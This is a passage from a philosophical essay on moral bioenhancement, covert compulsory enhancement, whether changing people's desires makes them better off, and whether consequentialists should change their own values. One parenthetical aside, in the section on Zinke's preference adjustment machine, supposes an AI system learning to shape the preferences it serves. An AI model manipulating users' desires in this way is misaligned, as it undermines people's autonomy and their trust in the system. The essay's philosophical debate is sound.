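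Reviews are little more encouraging. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (2024), a systematic review of drugs that act on stress hormones, found only one eligible study of moral decisions among 6,375 search results, too few to review. In that study, propranolol, a beta blocker, made people more likely to judge harmful actions unacceptable. Terbeck and Francis, in *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement*, also report that propranolol can change moral judgements, but they conclude that attempts to enhance moral behaviour in general have more side effects than intended effects. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reaches a similar conclusion about brain stimulation, and warns that greater empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders.

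On this evidence, nobody could responsibly claim that a compulsory programme would raise total welfare. But the evidence is about particular drugs, and researchers may develop better ones.

### Keeping it secret

The harm done by mistrust depends on people finding out. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. He assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent Ultimate Harm, and compares two programmes that differ only in whether the public knows. If people know, some will refuse, as they refuse vaccines, and the chance of preventing Ultimate Harm falls. The authorities will have to penalise or even imprison those who refuse. Some who comply will also suffer from knowing that they have been altered against their will.

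Crutchfield considers other values besides utility. He thinks secrecy is better for utility, liberty, equality and fairness, while openness is better for transparency, solidarity and perhaps trust. He admits that exposure of a secret programme could destabilise society, but answers that a catastrophe would do so too, and that an open programme makes a catastrophe more likely. Judging this answer requires an estimate of how long the secret would last. Even if the chance of exposure were only 2% a year, the programme would be slightly more likely than not to be exposed within 35 years. Secrecy also hides mistakes, because a doctor who sees a strange new symptom cannot trace it to a treatment she has never heard of.

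Crutchfield also claims that secrecy is better for autonomy, because people who do not know about the treatment can more easily embrace their new motives as their own. Yet he concedes that the motives are not their own, so the argument seems to show only that secrecy makes people feel autonomous. Alexander Zambrano argues in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* that autonomy is a reason to prefer an open programme, and Crutchfield defends his own view in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). In his original article, Crutchfield allows that his argument "cuts both ways", since someone appalled by secret enhancement might conclude that enhancement should not be compulsory. He argues in a later book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), that it should be both compulsory and covert.

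Sidgwick held that, on utilitarian principles, secrecy may make an act right that would be wrong if done openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion itself fairly secret. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if the theory itself would give sufficient reason for some people not to believe it and rely on it. Williams mocked Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend it in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that consequentialism seems to imply that some acts are right only if done in secret. Hooker opposes esoteric morality, but agrees in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that standard act consequentialism has this implication, because doing something and recommending it are separate acts with separate results. He notes that de Lazari-Radek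 and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

The argument from mistrust is therefore weaker than it looks. It gives the islanders a reason not to drug Nora if she is likely to find out, but it also gives them a reason to hide it well if they do drug her. Once people know that their rulers are act consequentialists, a promise never to tamper with anyone's values will not reassure them much, since such rulers would make the same promise if they were already tampering.

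The other indirect reasons also depend on facts that could change. Suppose doctors had tested the better drug for thirty years, had an antidote to it, and worked under inspectors whom no government could dismiss. The risks of error and abuse would be much smaller, and a good enough forecaster, human or artificial, would reduce them further. Changing one painter's ambitions would also not make human opinion much less varied. Today there is a strong presumption against changing people's values without their consent, and anyone proposing an exception should need far better evidence than anyone now has. But if the islanders could show that q was 1%, the expected total with the drug would be 46.72, and an act consequentialist would have to tell them to use it.

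## Is a person better off when their desires are changed to fit the world?

The islanders' total of 47 includes a welfare of 7 for Nora, one unit more than she had when she could paint. Someone who thinks the better drug harms her, however safe it is, can reply that the figure of 7 is wrong. After the drug she gets what she wants, but only because it has changed what she wants. Whether that makes her better off depends on what welfare is.

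### Hedonism and the electrodes

According to hedonism, the 7 may well be right. Nora sleeps well and enjoys treating patients, so her life is more pleasant than before. On this view, her old wish to paint matters only for the pleasure and frustration it used to cause her.

J. J. C. Smart, defending utilitarianism in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), drew on an experiment by the psychologists Olds and Milner. They put electrodes into the brains of rats and found that a rat would neglect its food to press a lever that stimulated certain regions, sometimes every few seconds for hours. Smart imagined a man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, another for the pleasure of eating, and so on. In real life such a man might lose interest in everything else, so Smart supposed that he did his full share of work, spent his evenings stimulating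 his brain and suffered no ill effects, and that technology had made life secure enough for most people to do the same. Smart concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call this a satisfactory state of society.

Smart did not much like this conclusion, and he explained part of our reluctance to accept it by distinguishing contentment with a state while we are in it from contentment at the prospect of it. We might be contented tomorrow as electrode operators and still be discontented at the prospect today, because today we want to write a book or get into a cricket team. The reverse also happens. Smart once bought a cable car ticket knowing that he would soon be hanging over a chasm and wishing he had never got in, yet he would have been annoyed if he had been unable to get one. He thought that when we call people happy, we are partly welcoming the idea of being in their state of mind.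 So we may refuse to call the operator happy while admitting that he enjoys himself.

This describes our reluctance well, but it gives a hedonist little reason to act on that reluctance. If a woman dreads the electrodes for a week and then enjoys them for forty years, the week hardly affects her total pleasure. If someone implants them while she sleeps, she feels no dread at all. Smart accepted that some utilitarians prefer the higher pleasures for their own sake and others do not. He regarded this as an ultimate difference in attitude, which could one day lead the two groups to recommend very different things.

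Desires may also matter more to hedonists than they seem to. Smart borrows Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that people enjoy an activity when they want to be doing it and no other activity tempts them. A man playing golf will not enjoy his round if he keeps wishing he were at a philosophy lecture. If Ryle is right, we could improve the man's afternoon by removing his interest in philosophy, so a hedonist has much the same reason as a desire theorist to change people's desires.

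### Two ways to satisfy a desire

A desire is satisfied if and only if what the person desires is the case, whether or not the person ever finds out. So we can satisfy people's desires by changing the world to fit the desires or the desires to fit the world. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a utilitarian who wants as much satisfaction as possible has no reason to care which method we use. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can fetch her an apple or make her want the banana. If Ben is starving, we can feed him or make him want to die.

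Most people would fetch the apple, and nearly everyone would feed Ben. But Zinke argues that it is sometimes right to change the desire. In one of her cases, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star, but her voice is terrible and singing lessons won't help. Her parents can't make her a pop star, so they should try to interest her in something else, such as painting or sport. In another case, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both, and they want to go together. Changing the world won't satisfy them both, so a friend who wants them both to be satisfied should try to change what one of them wants.

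I think these verdicts are hard to resist, but there is another explanation for them.

 

Ann presumably also wants to have friends and to be good at something, and years of failed auditions would frustrate those desires too. The couple want a happy honeymoon more than either wants a particular view. In both cases, changing one desire serves others the person already has. So the cases show that changing a desire can be right, but they are weaker evidence that a new, satisfied desire is a benefit in itself.

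Zinke has a further case that does test this. Her preference adjustment machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied desires and creates extremely strong desires for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person now badly wants it to be even. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she wants that too. Once everyone is on the machine, the existing population has as much satisfaction as it could possibly have, and nobody has had to grow any food or cure any disease to achieve it. A utilitarian who counts all satisfied desires must say that we ought to plug ourselves in, and everyone else as well. (An AI system that learned to shape the preferences it serves would be doing something similar on a smaller scale.)

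Zinke finds it hard to accept that changing a person's desires to fit the world makes them better off, and she addresses the rest of her paper to readers who agree. Counting only informed desires does not avoid this result. If someone knows that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday and wants that to be true, her desire does not rest on a mistake that more information could correct.

### Wanting to keep one's desires

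One objection is that most people do not want a machine to change their desires. A desire theorist can count the frustration of this higher-order desire as a loss.

Suppose Clara wants to get her novel published (strength 5), to live near her sister (strength 3), for her football club to win the league (strength 2), and for nobody to change what she wants (strength 8). She lives near her sister, but no publisher will take the novel and the club never wins. If we leave her alone, the strengths of her satisfied desires add up to 3 + 8 = 11.

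Now suppose someone makes her want the novel to stay in a drawer and the club to finish fourth, as strongly as she used to want the opposite. All three of her desires about the world are satisfied, which gives 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, but her desire not to be changed is frustrated and adds nothing. She is slightly worse off than if she had been left alone, so the objection seems to work.

Zinke replies that whoever is changing Clara should first change her higher-order desire, perhaps into an equally strong desire to have exactly the desires she is about to get. She then scores 5 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 18. If we also subtract the strengths of her frustrated desires, Clara scores 4 when left alone, 2 when only her desires about the world are changed, and still 18 when everything is changed. If she also has a desire about her higher-order desire, they should start with that one. Zinke adds that if the series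 of higher-order desires never ends, they should change all the relevant desires at once.

Clara might try to block this with a desire that nobody change any of her desires, including this one. Zinke concedes in a note that, if such a desire makes sense, nobody can change it without violating it. But violating it only subtracts from the total. If we subtract 8, changing everything still scores 10, which is more than 4. If the desire were much stronger, the people changing her could make her new desires stronger too, since the theory doesn't limit how strong a desire can be.

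Higher-order desires make changing a person's desires more complicated, and in practice that may be enough to make it a bad idea. They do not make it wrong in principle, because they are desires like any others and somebody can change them too.

### A pill, a drug and a pilot

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a case closer to ordinary life than Zinke's machine. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately replace his current desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so the pill will increase the satisfaction in his life as a whole. If Sam would be heartbroken, we can suppose there is a pill for Sam as well.

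On a theory that adds up all satisfied desires, Arneson would be better off with the pill. John Rawls had this sort of implication in mind when he objected, in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, that such theories treat us as "bare persons", who would exchange any of their aims or attachments. In the passage that Zinke quotes, Rawls says that such people must be ready to "abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever this is likely to bring more satisfaction overall.

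A utilitarian can answer that people who are always ready to leave their husbands make bad wives, so it is better on the whole if people are not like that. This is probably true, but it concerns what people should be like when they make decisions. Rawls can still object to the theory's implication that the pill would improve Arneson's life even though he would lose everyone he loves.

A person whose desires are changed need not end up with a shallow life. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* discusses Dale Dorsey's case of Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the remaining tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her want to remain a pilot. As the paper explains, she will be doing what she wants to do either way, so her welfare will be the same if all else is equal. If her reasons of self-interest depend only on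 her welfare, she has as much reason to take the pill as to go into space. An act utilitarian would have to permit either choice, and would have to require her to take the pill if it made her new desire even slightly stronger than her old one.

We could avoid this result by saying that what is good for Faith is what she would now want on the whole if she accurately foresaw and imagined all the consequences. She now wants to be an astronaut, so an astronaut's life is better for her. But if she takes the pill, a pilot's life will be better for her tomorrow by the same test. It is odd that a life could become better for her overnight when nothing that happens in it has changed. Saving for a pension also seems good for a young man who does not care what happens to him at seventy, even when he imagines it clearly, but the test implies that it is not.

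Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug challenges any theory that measures well-being by adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime. After one injection, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire is not painful unless you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and you have a lifetime's supply of the drug. The injections give you no pleasure, and the rest of your life goes on as before. You would rather not be addicted and will always regret it, though only mildly. If satisfying the craving adds 10 to your total each day and the regret subtracts 2, your total rises by 8 every day until you die. Yet it is hard to believe that the drug has made you better off.

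Parfit answered by counting only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a considerable part of it. This excludes the desire for this morning's injection but includes your preference for a life without the addiction over a life with it. Becoming addicted therefore makes your life worse, however many cravings you satisfy.

This seems the right verdict on the drug, but it depends on your continuing to regret the addiction. Arneson's pill could change his global preferences too, so that he looks back over both halves of his life and is glad he took it. We would then have to decide whether his earlier or later global preference counts, which is the problem we had with Faith. Global preferences also leave out too many individuals. Babies and most animals presumably have no opinion about their lives as a whole, but their lives can certainly go well or badly.

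Someone might say instead that a life of philosophy with Sam and a life of television are too different to compare. Then we could not conclude that Arneson ought to take the pill, but his welfare would also give us no reason to stop him if he were about to swallow it by mistake.

### Goods that do not depend on desire

Perhaps the desire theory is the problem. Anyone who thinks Arneson would lose by taking the pill can easily name his marriage, his friends and his work in philosophy as the things he would lose. If these are good for him whether or not he wants them, as many objective-list theorists would say, then removing his desire for them does not make up for their loss. An objective-list theorist can also say that Nora's friendships are worth less once her neighbours are secretly drugging her.

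But losses of this kind can be outweighed by other goods on the list.

Suppose that Nora's original welfare of 6 consists of 2 units each of pleasure, achievement and autonomy. The better drug takes away all her autonomy, but she becomes an excellent doctor, so her achievement stays at 2, and her pleasure rises to 5. Her welfare therefore rises from 6 to 7, even though she has lost the autonomy that made up a third of it. We could give autonomy more weight, but for any finite weight, enough pleasure would still compensate her for losing it.

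We could also combine the goods by some method other than addition. Smart suggests, as a very rough analogy, that pleasantness in Mill's theory works like x in the product x × y × z, so that if x is zero the product is zero. If autonomy worked like this, a life with no autonomy would be worth nothing, however pleasant it was, and the better drug would be a disaster for Nora. But a drug that only halved her autonomy might still benefit her. If it reduced her autonomy from 2 to 1 and tripled her pleasure from 2 to 6, while the third factor stayed at 2, the product would rise from 8 to 12. Multiplying also implies that the life of a baby, who has no autonomy yet, is worth nothing, which is hard to believe.

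On an objective list theory, a change can even be good for someone when it would be bad for him on a desire theory. Suppose a man is satisfied with his television and his sermons, and a pill would turn him into someone like Arneson, with close friends, difficult interests and more disappointments. A list theorist who thinks Arneson's pill is bad for Arneson should presumably think this pill is good for the other man, even if he begs us not to give it to him. His autonomy may be on the list, but only as one good to be promoted and weighed against the others.

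### Counting only existing desires

Zinke suggests a priority rule she calls the Preference Principle, on which we should satisfy people's actual desires first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. The rule fits her cases well, since it lets Ann's parents interest her in painting and keeps people off the machine. Taken literally, though, it could be very expensive, because it could require us to satisfy a strange desire with money that would have fed a town.

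Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify any such rule. The natural reasons for it are that people should form their own preferences, or that changing their preferences threatens their autonomy or identity. But a theory that aims only to maximise satisfaction has no obvious place for these concerns.

Brian Barry, replying to Rawls in 1989, thought that the theory of welfare itself should give priority to existing desires. Jan Narveson had said of population that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", and Barry suggested taking the same attitude to desires. Philosophers now call this a preference-affecting view: satisfying the desires people already have is good, but creating new satisfied desires is neutral. On this view, fetching Ann the apple she wants benefits her, but making her want the banana does not.

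The view that changing a person's desires to fit the world does not make them better off has some intuitive support. Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do a woman a favour by painting a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red. Most people would say no. There is also something backwards about changing a desire to fit the world. If I believe that it is raining, I should check the weather, and it would be absurd to turn on a hose to make my belief true. Desires seem to work the other way round, so the world should be changed to fit them.

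Clara's scores change a great deal if we count only the desires she had before anyone interfered:

| Option | All satisfied desires | Only existing desires |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 11 | 11 |
| Change her desires about the novel and the club | 10 | 3 |
| Change her higher-order desire as well | 18 | 3 |

Living near her sister still counts for 3 in every case. Her new desires count for nothing. Her old desire not to be changed still counts against the change after she has lost that desire, so Zinke's trick of changing the higher-order desire first no longer works.

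Without that desire, Clara would score 3 whether or not anyone changed her. An act consequentialist who held this view would then have to approve of rewriting what she wants if it were even slightly more convenient for somebody else. So a preference-affecting view protects people from such changes mainly when they mind being changed, or when the change frustrates something else they want.

It also leaves the islanders with more to gain than Nora has to lose. Suppose that, on this view, her welfare after the better drug is 3 rather than 7, because she no longer paints and her new love of medicine counts for nothing. Her four neighbours still have 10 each, so the total is 43, while persuasion gives 40. Persuasion would match the drug's total only if her welfare fell to 0. But with a welfare of 3 she is worse off than if the others had left her alone, so the drug is no longer better for everyone.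 She can again complain that they have sacrificed her, and maximin and leximin again count against the drug.

### Which desires already exist?

It is difficult to say which desires should count. Counting only those a person has now seems to leave out some benefits. Suppose a hypnotist is about to make Clara want a cello, and her brother, who cannot stop him, orders one to arrive in time. Her brother surely does her some good, even though she does not yet have the desire he will satisfy.

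We might judge every life a person could have led by the desires she has at any time in her actual life. This view, called actualism, implies that she could have been well off in a life that gave her nothing she would have wanted while living it, provided that it would have satisfied her actual desires. Krister Bykvist raises another difficulty with a case in which you will wish you were single if you marry, and wish you had married if you stay single. Whichever you choose, your actual desires will favour the other option. You could choose the option you would regret less, but you would need a further rule for comparing regrets, which your actual desires cannot provide.

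Fehige's solution, antifrustrationism, is that frustrated desires are bad for us and satisfying a desire is good only because it spares us the frustration. This explains why creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good, and why it is still worth satisfying a desire once someone has it. But it implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better than no life at all. It also implies that changing Clara's desires is better than leaving her alone. Leaving her alone scores −7 for the novel and the football, while changing all her desires to fit the world, or simply deleting them, leaves no frustration and scores 0.

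Another possibility is to ignore a desire only when judging an act that would determine whether it exists. The hypnotist then does not benefit Clara by giving her a desire for a cello and supplying one, but her brother does benefit her by ordering one. Both verdicts are right, but they make Clara's welfare depend on whose act is being judged. The hypnotist and the brother could agree about everything that will happen to her and still assign different levels of welfare to her life. Sum-ranking adds up a single number for each person, so they would also calculate different values of W, and two perfect act consequentialists could disagree about which outcome is best.

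Dorsey avoids this by keeping the same account of welfare and changing the account of our reasons. He thinks we have a self-interested reason to do something only if it promotes what we want independently of doing it. On this view, Faith ought to become an astronaut even if the pill would give her more welfare. Many people will find it odd that she could have a stronger self-interested reason to choose the life in which she is worse off. In any case, an act utilitarian cannot use this reply, because under act utilitarianism what we ought to do depends on welfare.

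### The cost of being neutral

Some new desires seem to make a life better. If someone introduces a friend to chess and she comes to love it, it is natural to say he has done her a favour. A preference-affecting view can often explain this by pointing to desires she already had, such as for company or for something to do on Sundays. That explanation is less convincing for a severely depressed man who wants almost nothing. If a treatment restored his interest in his family and his garden, we would not think it good only because it served the few desires he had left. Existing desires also don't explain why it is bad for a newborn baby to die, since the baby has hardly any desires about the years it would lose.

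It seems clearly bad to give someone a lifelong craving for something she can never have. But if frustrated new desires count against changing someone's desires, and satisfied new desires never count in favour of it, almost any education will look harmful, because every child who learns to care about things will sometimes be disappointed.

If creating a satisfied desire is neutral, then creating a person whose desires will all be satisfied seems to be neutral too. Many people accept this, and Pettit's preference for making people happy over making more happy people is close to it. But it greatly changes how bad human extinction would be. The deaths of eight billion people would still be terrible, but the loss of everyone who might have lived after them would make extinction worse only in so far as people now alive want humanity to continue. Persson and Savulescu's argument from Ultimate Harm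 would lose much of its force, because Ultimate Harm differs from other disasters in that worthwhile life never returns.

A compromise is to count new satisfied desires at a discount. If they count for half, changing all of Clara's desires scores 3 for her sister and 7.5 for everything new, for a total of 10.5, which is slightly worse than leaving her alone. If someone made the new desires twice as strong, however, the total would be 18. The discount therefore rules out changing Clara for a small gain but not for a large enough one, and it lets us say that the depressed man is better off with his garden.

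Neutrality also gives no guidance about which satisfiable desires to give a mind that does not exist yet. All of that mind's desires will be new, so on a preference-affecting view its maker has at most a reason to avoid desires that will be frustrated. Creating a mind that loves mathematics is then no better or worse than creating one that wants only to count blades of grass, provided that both get what they want and nobody else is affected.

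## Should consequentialists change their own values, even against consequentialism?

An act consequentialist has to judge her own values by the same standard as everyone else's. If she would do more good with different values, and changing them would have only minor drawbacks, she ought to change them. This applies even to her desire to do as much good as possible. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that consequentialism might well require people to give that desire a smaller place in their lives.

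### Parfit's argument

A pure do-gooder, in Parfit's phrase, is someone who always tries to make the outcome as good as possible. A world full of such people would probably go badly. Most happiness depends on other strong desires, such as love for particular people, and these conflict with always doing what is best. A do-gooder would leave his sick daughter's bedside as soon as somebody else's child needed him slightly more, and she would know this about him. He would also be willing to kill whenever he thought it would be for the best, and he would sometimes be wrong. The argument is roughly this:

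1. If we were all pure do-gooders, the outcome would be worse than if we had certain other motives.
2. According to consequentialism, it is wrong to make the outcome worse than it could be.
3. So, according to consequentialism, it would be wrong to make ourselves pure do-gooders, or to remain pure do-gooders if we could change.

Consequentialism can require people to give up consequentialist values without contradicting itself, because it is a standard of rightness and need not be anyone's motive. *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* quotes the jurist John Austin, who wrote in 1832 that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to the common weal".

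Losing a motive is also different from losing a belief. The father could come to love his daughter far more than strangers and still believe that consequentialism is true. But perhaps his love would cool if he kept believing it for long. In that case he might do more good by giving up the belief as well. A theory is self-effacing for a person if it implies that she ought not to accept it. In *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, Venkatesh uses "accept" to mean, roughly, being disposed to use the theory in practical reasoning.

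Parfit thought that a self-effacing theory could still be true. Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, disagrees. He accepts that a claim in nuclear physics can be true even if it is too dangerous to publish, but he thinks moral claims are different, because part of what we mean by calling a kind of conduct morally wrong is that people ought in general to discourage it publicly as wrong. He therefore doubts that consequentialists' standard of wrongness is a moral one if they ought to keep it out of schools and sermons.

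Even if Adams is right about the word "wrong", a consequentialist could reply that she cares about what she has most reason to do, whatever we call it. If she has most reason to bring about the best outcome, and the outcome would be better if she stopped believing this, then she has most reason to stop believing it.

### Clare

Parfit's best-known example of someone with the right motives is Clare, a convinced consequentialist who loves her child. She can either benefit him or give a stranger a much greater benefit, and she chooses her child.

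Suppose the child would gain 2 units of welfare and the stranger would gain 6, so Clare's choice to help her child produces 4 units less than helping the stranger would. A mother who would have helped the stranger must love her child less, and as a result the two of them would lose 500 units over his whole childhood. Clare also can't switch off her love for an afternoon and then recover it, a kind of "fine-tuning" that Parfit says is impossible. Her love is therefore among the best motives she could have, although it leads her to do something that consequentialism condemns.

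Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. Clare acts wrongly, since she could have helped the stranger if she had wanted to. But she has no reason to feel guilty, and nobody else has reason to resent what she did, because guilt and resentment would only weaken a love she ought to keep.

Adams finds it hard to understand what it means to call Clare's act morally wrong if she is fully responsible for it but it should provoke neither blame nor remorse. A consequentialist may reply that "wrong" means some other act would have had a better outcome. But that makes consequentialism true by definition, and most people who argue about right and wrong do not seem to be arguing about whether another act would have had a better outcome.

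*Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?* (Skidmore 2017) defends blameless wrongdoing with an analogy. A rational person cares deeply about having true beliefs. Suppose a visitor to a cathedral hears that it burned in 1194, knows he will forget the date, and can't be bothered to write it down. Two years later he tells a friend that it burned in 1195. He could easily have avoided this false belief, but he is not irrational. Similarly, a good person can care deeply about acting rightly without caring about every tiny departure from the best outcome.

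This works well when little is at stake, but less well when the stranger will die without Clare's help and her child only wants to be on time for a party. We would probably say that a mother's love should not lead her to let the stranger die. If Clare's love would inevitably lead her to do so, and was still the best motive available to her, a consequentialist would have to say that she had let someone die for the sake of a party and that nobody should blame her.

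### Projects and integrity

Bernard Williams argued, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism*, that accepting consequentialism is incompatible with pursuing the projects that make life meaningful. Suppose Nora is a consequentialist, and the islanders openly offer her the better drug. If she takes it, she will stop caring about painting, but total welfare will be 47 instead of 40, so as a consequentialist she ought to take it. Her painting counts only for what it adds to total welfare, even though she has built her life around it. Williams thought this attacked people's integrity, by which he meant something like the connection between what they do and the projects and convictions they most deeply identify with.

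A related complaint is that consequentialism is alienating. If a man looks after his wife because this is an efficient way to increase total welfare, he seems distant from her and from his own affection for her. Peter Railton replied in 1984 by describing a sophisticated consequentialist, who tries to lead the life that does the most good without always aiming at the good when acting.

Chappell (2017), in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, explains the idea with a hedonist called Sophie, who wants the happiest life she can have. When a distraught friend rings at three in the morning, Sophie answers because she cares about her friend, although she would be happier asleep. She isn't thinking about her own happiness at that moment. But a psychological mechanism monitors her desires, and if it became clear that the friendship as a whole was making her life less happy, she would stop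 caring about the friend. A sophisticated utilitarian has the same kind of mechanism, except that it responds to everyone's welfare.

So Nora could spend all morning at her easel without thinking about the clinic, and care about her painting for its own sake. This is a good answer to the claim that consequentialists cannot have projects or friends. But it does not protect Nora's project in the way Williams wanted, because the mechanism that has let her keep her love of painting will also remove it once it is clear that she would do more good without it.

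A consequentialist may reply that no project deserves complete protection. If a man has built his life around avenging his father, everyone would be better off if he stopped wanting revenge. That is surely right, but it doesn't follow that every project must give way to even the smallest gain in total welfare.

### If only one person changes

Parfit's argument is about what would happen if we were all do-gooders, which doesn't imply that any one of us should avoid being one. Venkatesh shows this with an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman. A child falls through the ice in the middle of a pond while several adults stand around the edge. The ice will hold only one rescuer. If you know that nobody else will go, you ought to go, even though it would be a disaster if everyone did.

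Becoming a do-gooder may be like that. Suppose that k do-gooders in a town of 100 people change its total welfare by

10k − k²/5

compared with having none. If all 100 are do-gooders, the change is 1,000 − 2,000, a loss of 1,000. But the first do-gooder adds 9.8, and each further one adds something until there are 25 of them. So if nobody else in the town is a do-gooder, consequentialism implies that you should become one if you can.

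The example of trust shows why the curve might have this shape. If everyone were ready to break a promise for the greater good, promises would be worthless. But if only one woman is ready to break hers, most people will never notice, because they never rely on her. Venkatesh imagines her going into politics, betraying her allies whenever it helps her career, and using the power she gains to relieve poverty. She could never make a sincere promise, but the good she did might outweigh this. She would also very likely be one of only a few such people, because most people won't sacrifice their friendships and projects for the good of others.

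Parfit noticed this himself. He wrote that since most of us will go on loving certain people, consequentialism may require him to try to be a pure do-gooder. Venkatesh is puzzled that Parfit and Railton both noticed the point but still seemed to ignore it in their arguments.

Whether Clare should change her values depends on how much good that would do. Her child would lose a loving mother whatever other people were like, which gives her a reason to keep her love. But if caring less about him would let her save hundreds of strangers, the benefit to them would probably outweigh his loss. Consequentialism may therefore require a person with ordinary attachments to give them up, even though Parfit's argument about what would happen if everyone lost theirs seemed to show that it doesn't.

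Venkatesh thinks that a version of Parfit's argument does work for groups. Fred and Mary have a garden that needs both weeding and watering. It would be best if one of them weeded while the other watered, but if they both watered they would drown the plants. Each knows that the other will probably do nothing, and watering is more urgent, so each ought to water. Yet there is a sense in which the two of them, as a couple, ought not both to water. In the same way, a society ought perhaps not to accept consequentialism, even if each of its members ought to. It would then have no need to rebuke people who spend money on hobbies when they could have bought mosquito nets. Venkatesh admits that the result is odd, since the society would be discouraging its members from accepting a morality that is true and that each of them ought to accept. (Judging a code by what would happen if a whole society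 accepted it is the starting point of rule consequentialism.)

### Jack at Chartres

In Clare's case, it may be hard to separate the conflict between acts and motives from our feelings about mothers. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) gives a less emotional example. Jack, who loves art, is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. He had planned to stay for the morning, but he wants to see everything, so he is still there in the afternoon, studying some carvings on the choir screen that he won't remember very well. He will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark and struggle to find a bed. He knows he would be happier on balance if he left now, but he doesn't much care.

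Feldman put figures on the case, which Skidmore reports:

| Jack's motive | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see everything | 10 | −2 (he stays) | 8 |
| To maximise utility | 5 | 2 (he leaves early) | 7 |

The sightseeing motive is worth one unit more, because Jack enjoys the morning twice as much when he isn't trying to make the best use of it. But in the afternoon it leads him to stay, which is worth −2, when leaving would be worth 2. According to motive utilitarianism, one pattern of motives is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. Jack therefore has the right motive by this standard but does the wrong thing by that of act utilitarianism.

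If he had cared just as much about the cathedral and even more about utility, he could have enjoyed the morning and left on time, which would have been worth 12. Adams doubts that people can manage this, because he thinks a great concern "to squeeze out the last drop of utility" tends to spoil our enjoyment of life.

Adams also imagines that Jack used to be an excessively conscientious utilitarian who took a course of "capriciousness training" to cure himself. Adams thinks we should still judge Jack's lingering in the cathedral separately from the training, because Jack can walk out if he wants to, so his decision to stay is a new one. He rejects a comparison with a man who jumps from a burning building and breaks his leg when he lands. We don't say that the man rightly jumped but wrongly broke his leg, because once he had jumped he couldn't choose not to hit the ground.

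Adams also distinguishes the motives Jack ought to have from those he ought to try to have. If the training lowers Jack's welfare by 20 units and then raises it by 1 unit on each holiday, it is worthwhile only if he takes more than 20 holidays. So he could have the worse motive all his life and be right never to try to change it.

### Could Jack have left?

Feldman denies that the right motive and the right act conflict. He thinks we ought to bring about the best of the possible worlds accessible to us, where each accessible world is a way we could live out the rest of our lives. If Jack cannot leave early once he has the sightseeing motive, then 12 was never available. The best he could do was 8, so he is right to stay. If he could have changed his motive at two o'clock, then 12 was available, and he ought to have had one motive in the morning and another in the afternoon.

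Skidmore objects that Feldman's view confuses being unwilling with being unable. A man who dislikes sprouts won't eat them if there is something better in the house, but he is able to. If people could do only what their present motives might lead them to do, a bad enough character would excuse almost anything. Skidmore borrows the philosopher Elinor Mason's example of Angela, a lazy, malevolent woman who would fail if she tried to improve her motives. He imagines that Angela sees a toddler face down in a paddling pool on her way to work and drives on. On Feldman's view, saving the child was not one of her options, so she did the right thing by driving on.

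This seems a decisive objection to saying that Jack cannot leave. Skidmore concludes that the conflict is real but that utilitarians can accept it. A tennis player tries to win matches, and hitting as many perfect shots as possible may not be the way to win. Similarly, the life that does the most good may contain quite a few wrong acts.

In *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, McDougal (2022) tries to remove the conflict without saying that Jack is stuck. If motives do not determine what people do, Jack could have kept his love of the cathedral and left anyway, so his staying is simply a failing. If they do, he was still able to leave, but he would have needed a different motive, and McDougal counts the drawbacks of having that motive against leaving. He compares Jack to a mother who is carrying her daughter and could pick up her son only by putting the girl down. She is able to pick him up,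 but it would be a mistake because of the tantrum that would follow.

On Feldman's figures, however, it is not clear that the new motive would make Jack any worse off. By two o'clock he has already had his wonderful morning, and caring about utility for the rest of the day can't change that. Leaving is worth 4 units more than staying, so the new motive would have to do at least 4 units of harm in the afternoon to cancel the gain. McDougal adds such harm by giving Jack a companion who would be upset by "even a whiff of consequentialist motivation". This removes the conflict in this version of the story, but it shows only that leaving is sometimes a mistake. Where the new motive is harmless, Jack ought to adopt it and leave.

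Tucker, in *Consequentialism and Our Best Selves* (2022), agrees that we should have whichever motives make the outcome best, and gives two possible answers to the case of Clare. One is Feldman's, and the other is that "ought" has different meanings for acts and for motives. On this view, Clare ought to help the stranger, and she ought to love her child so much that she won't. There is no further sense in which she ought to do both, so morality does not require the impossible. Tucker accepts that we should then feel ambivalent about her, and thinks we already do.

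He also thinks Railton's sophisticated consequentialist leaves something out, because she judges her motives by the acts they lead to, and motives can matter in other ways. For example, a woman who discovers that her husband has looked after her purely out of duty will be hurt, even if he has always acted as a loving husband would.

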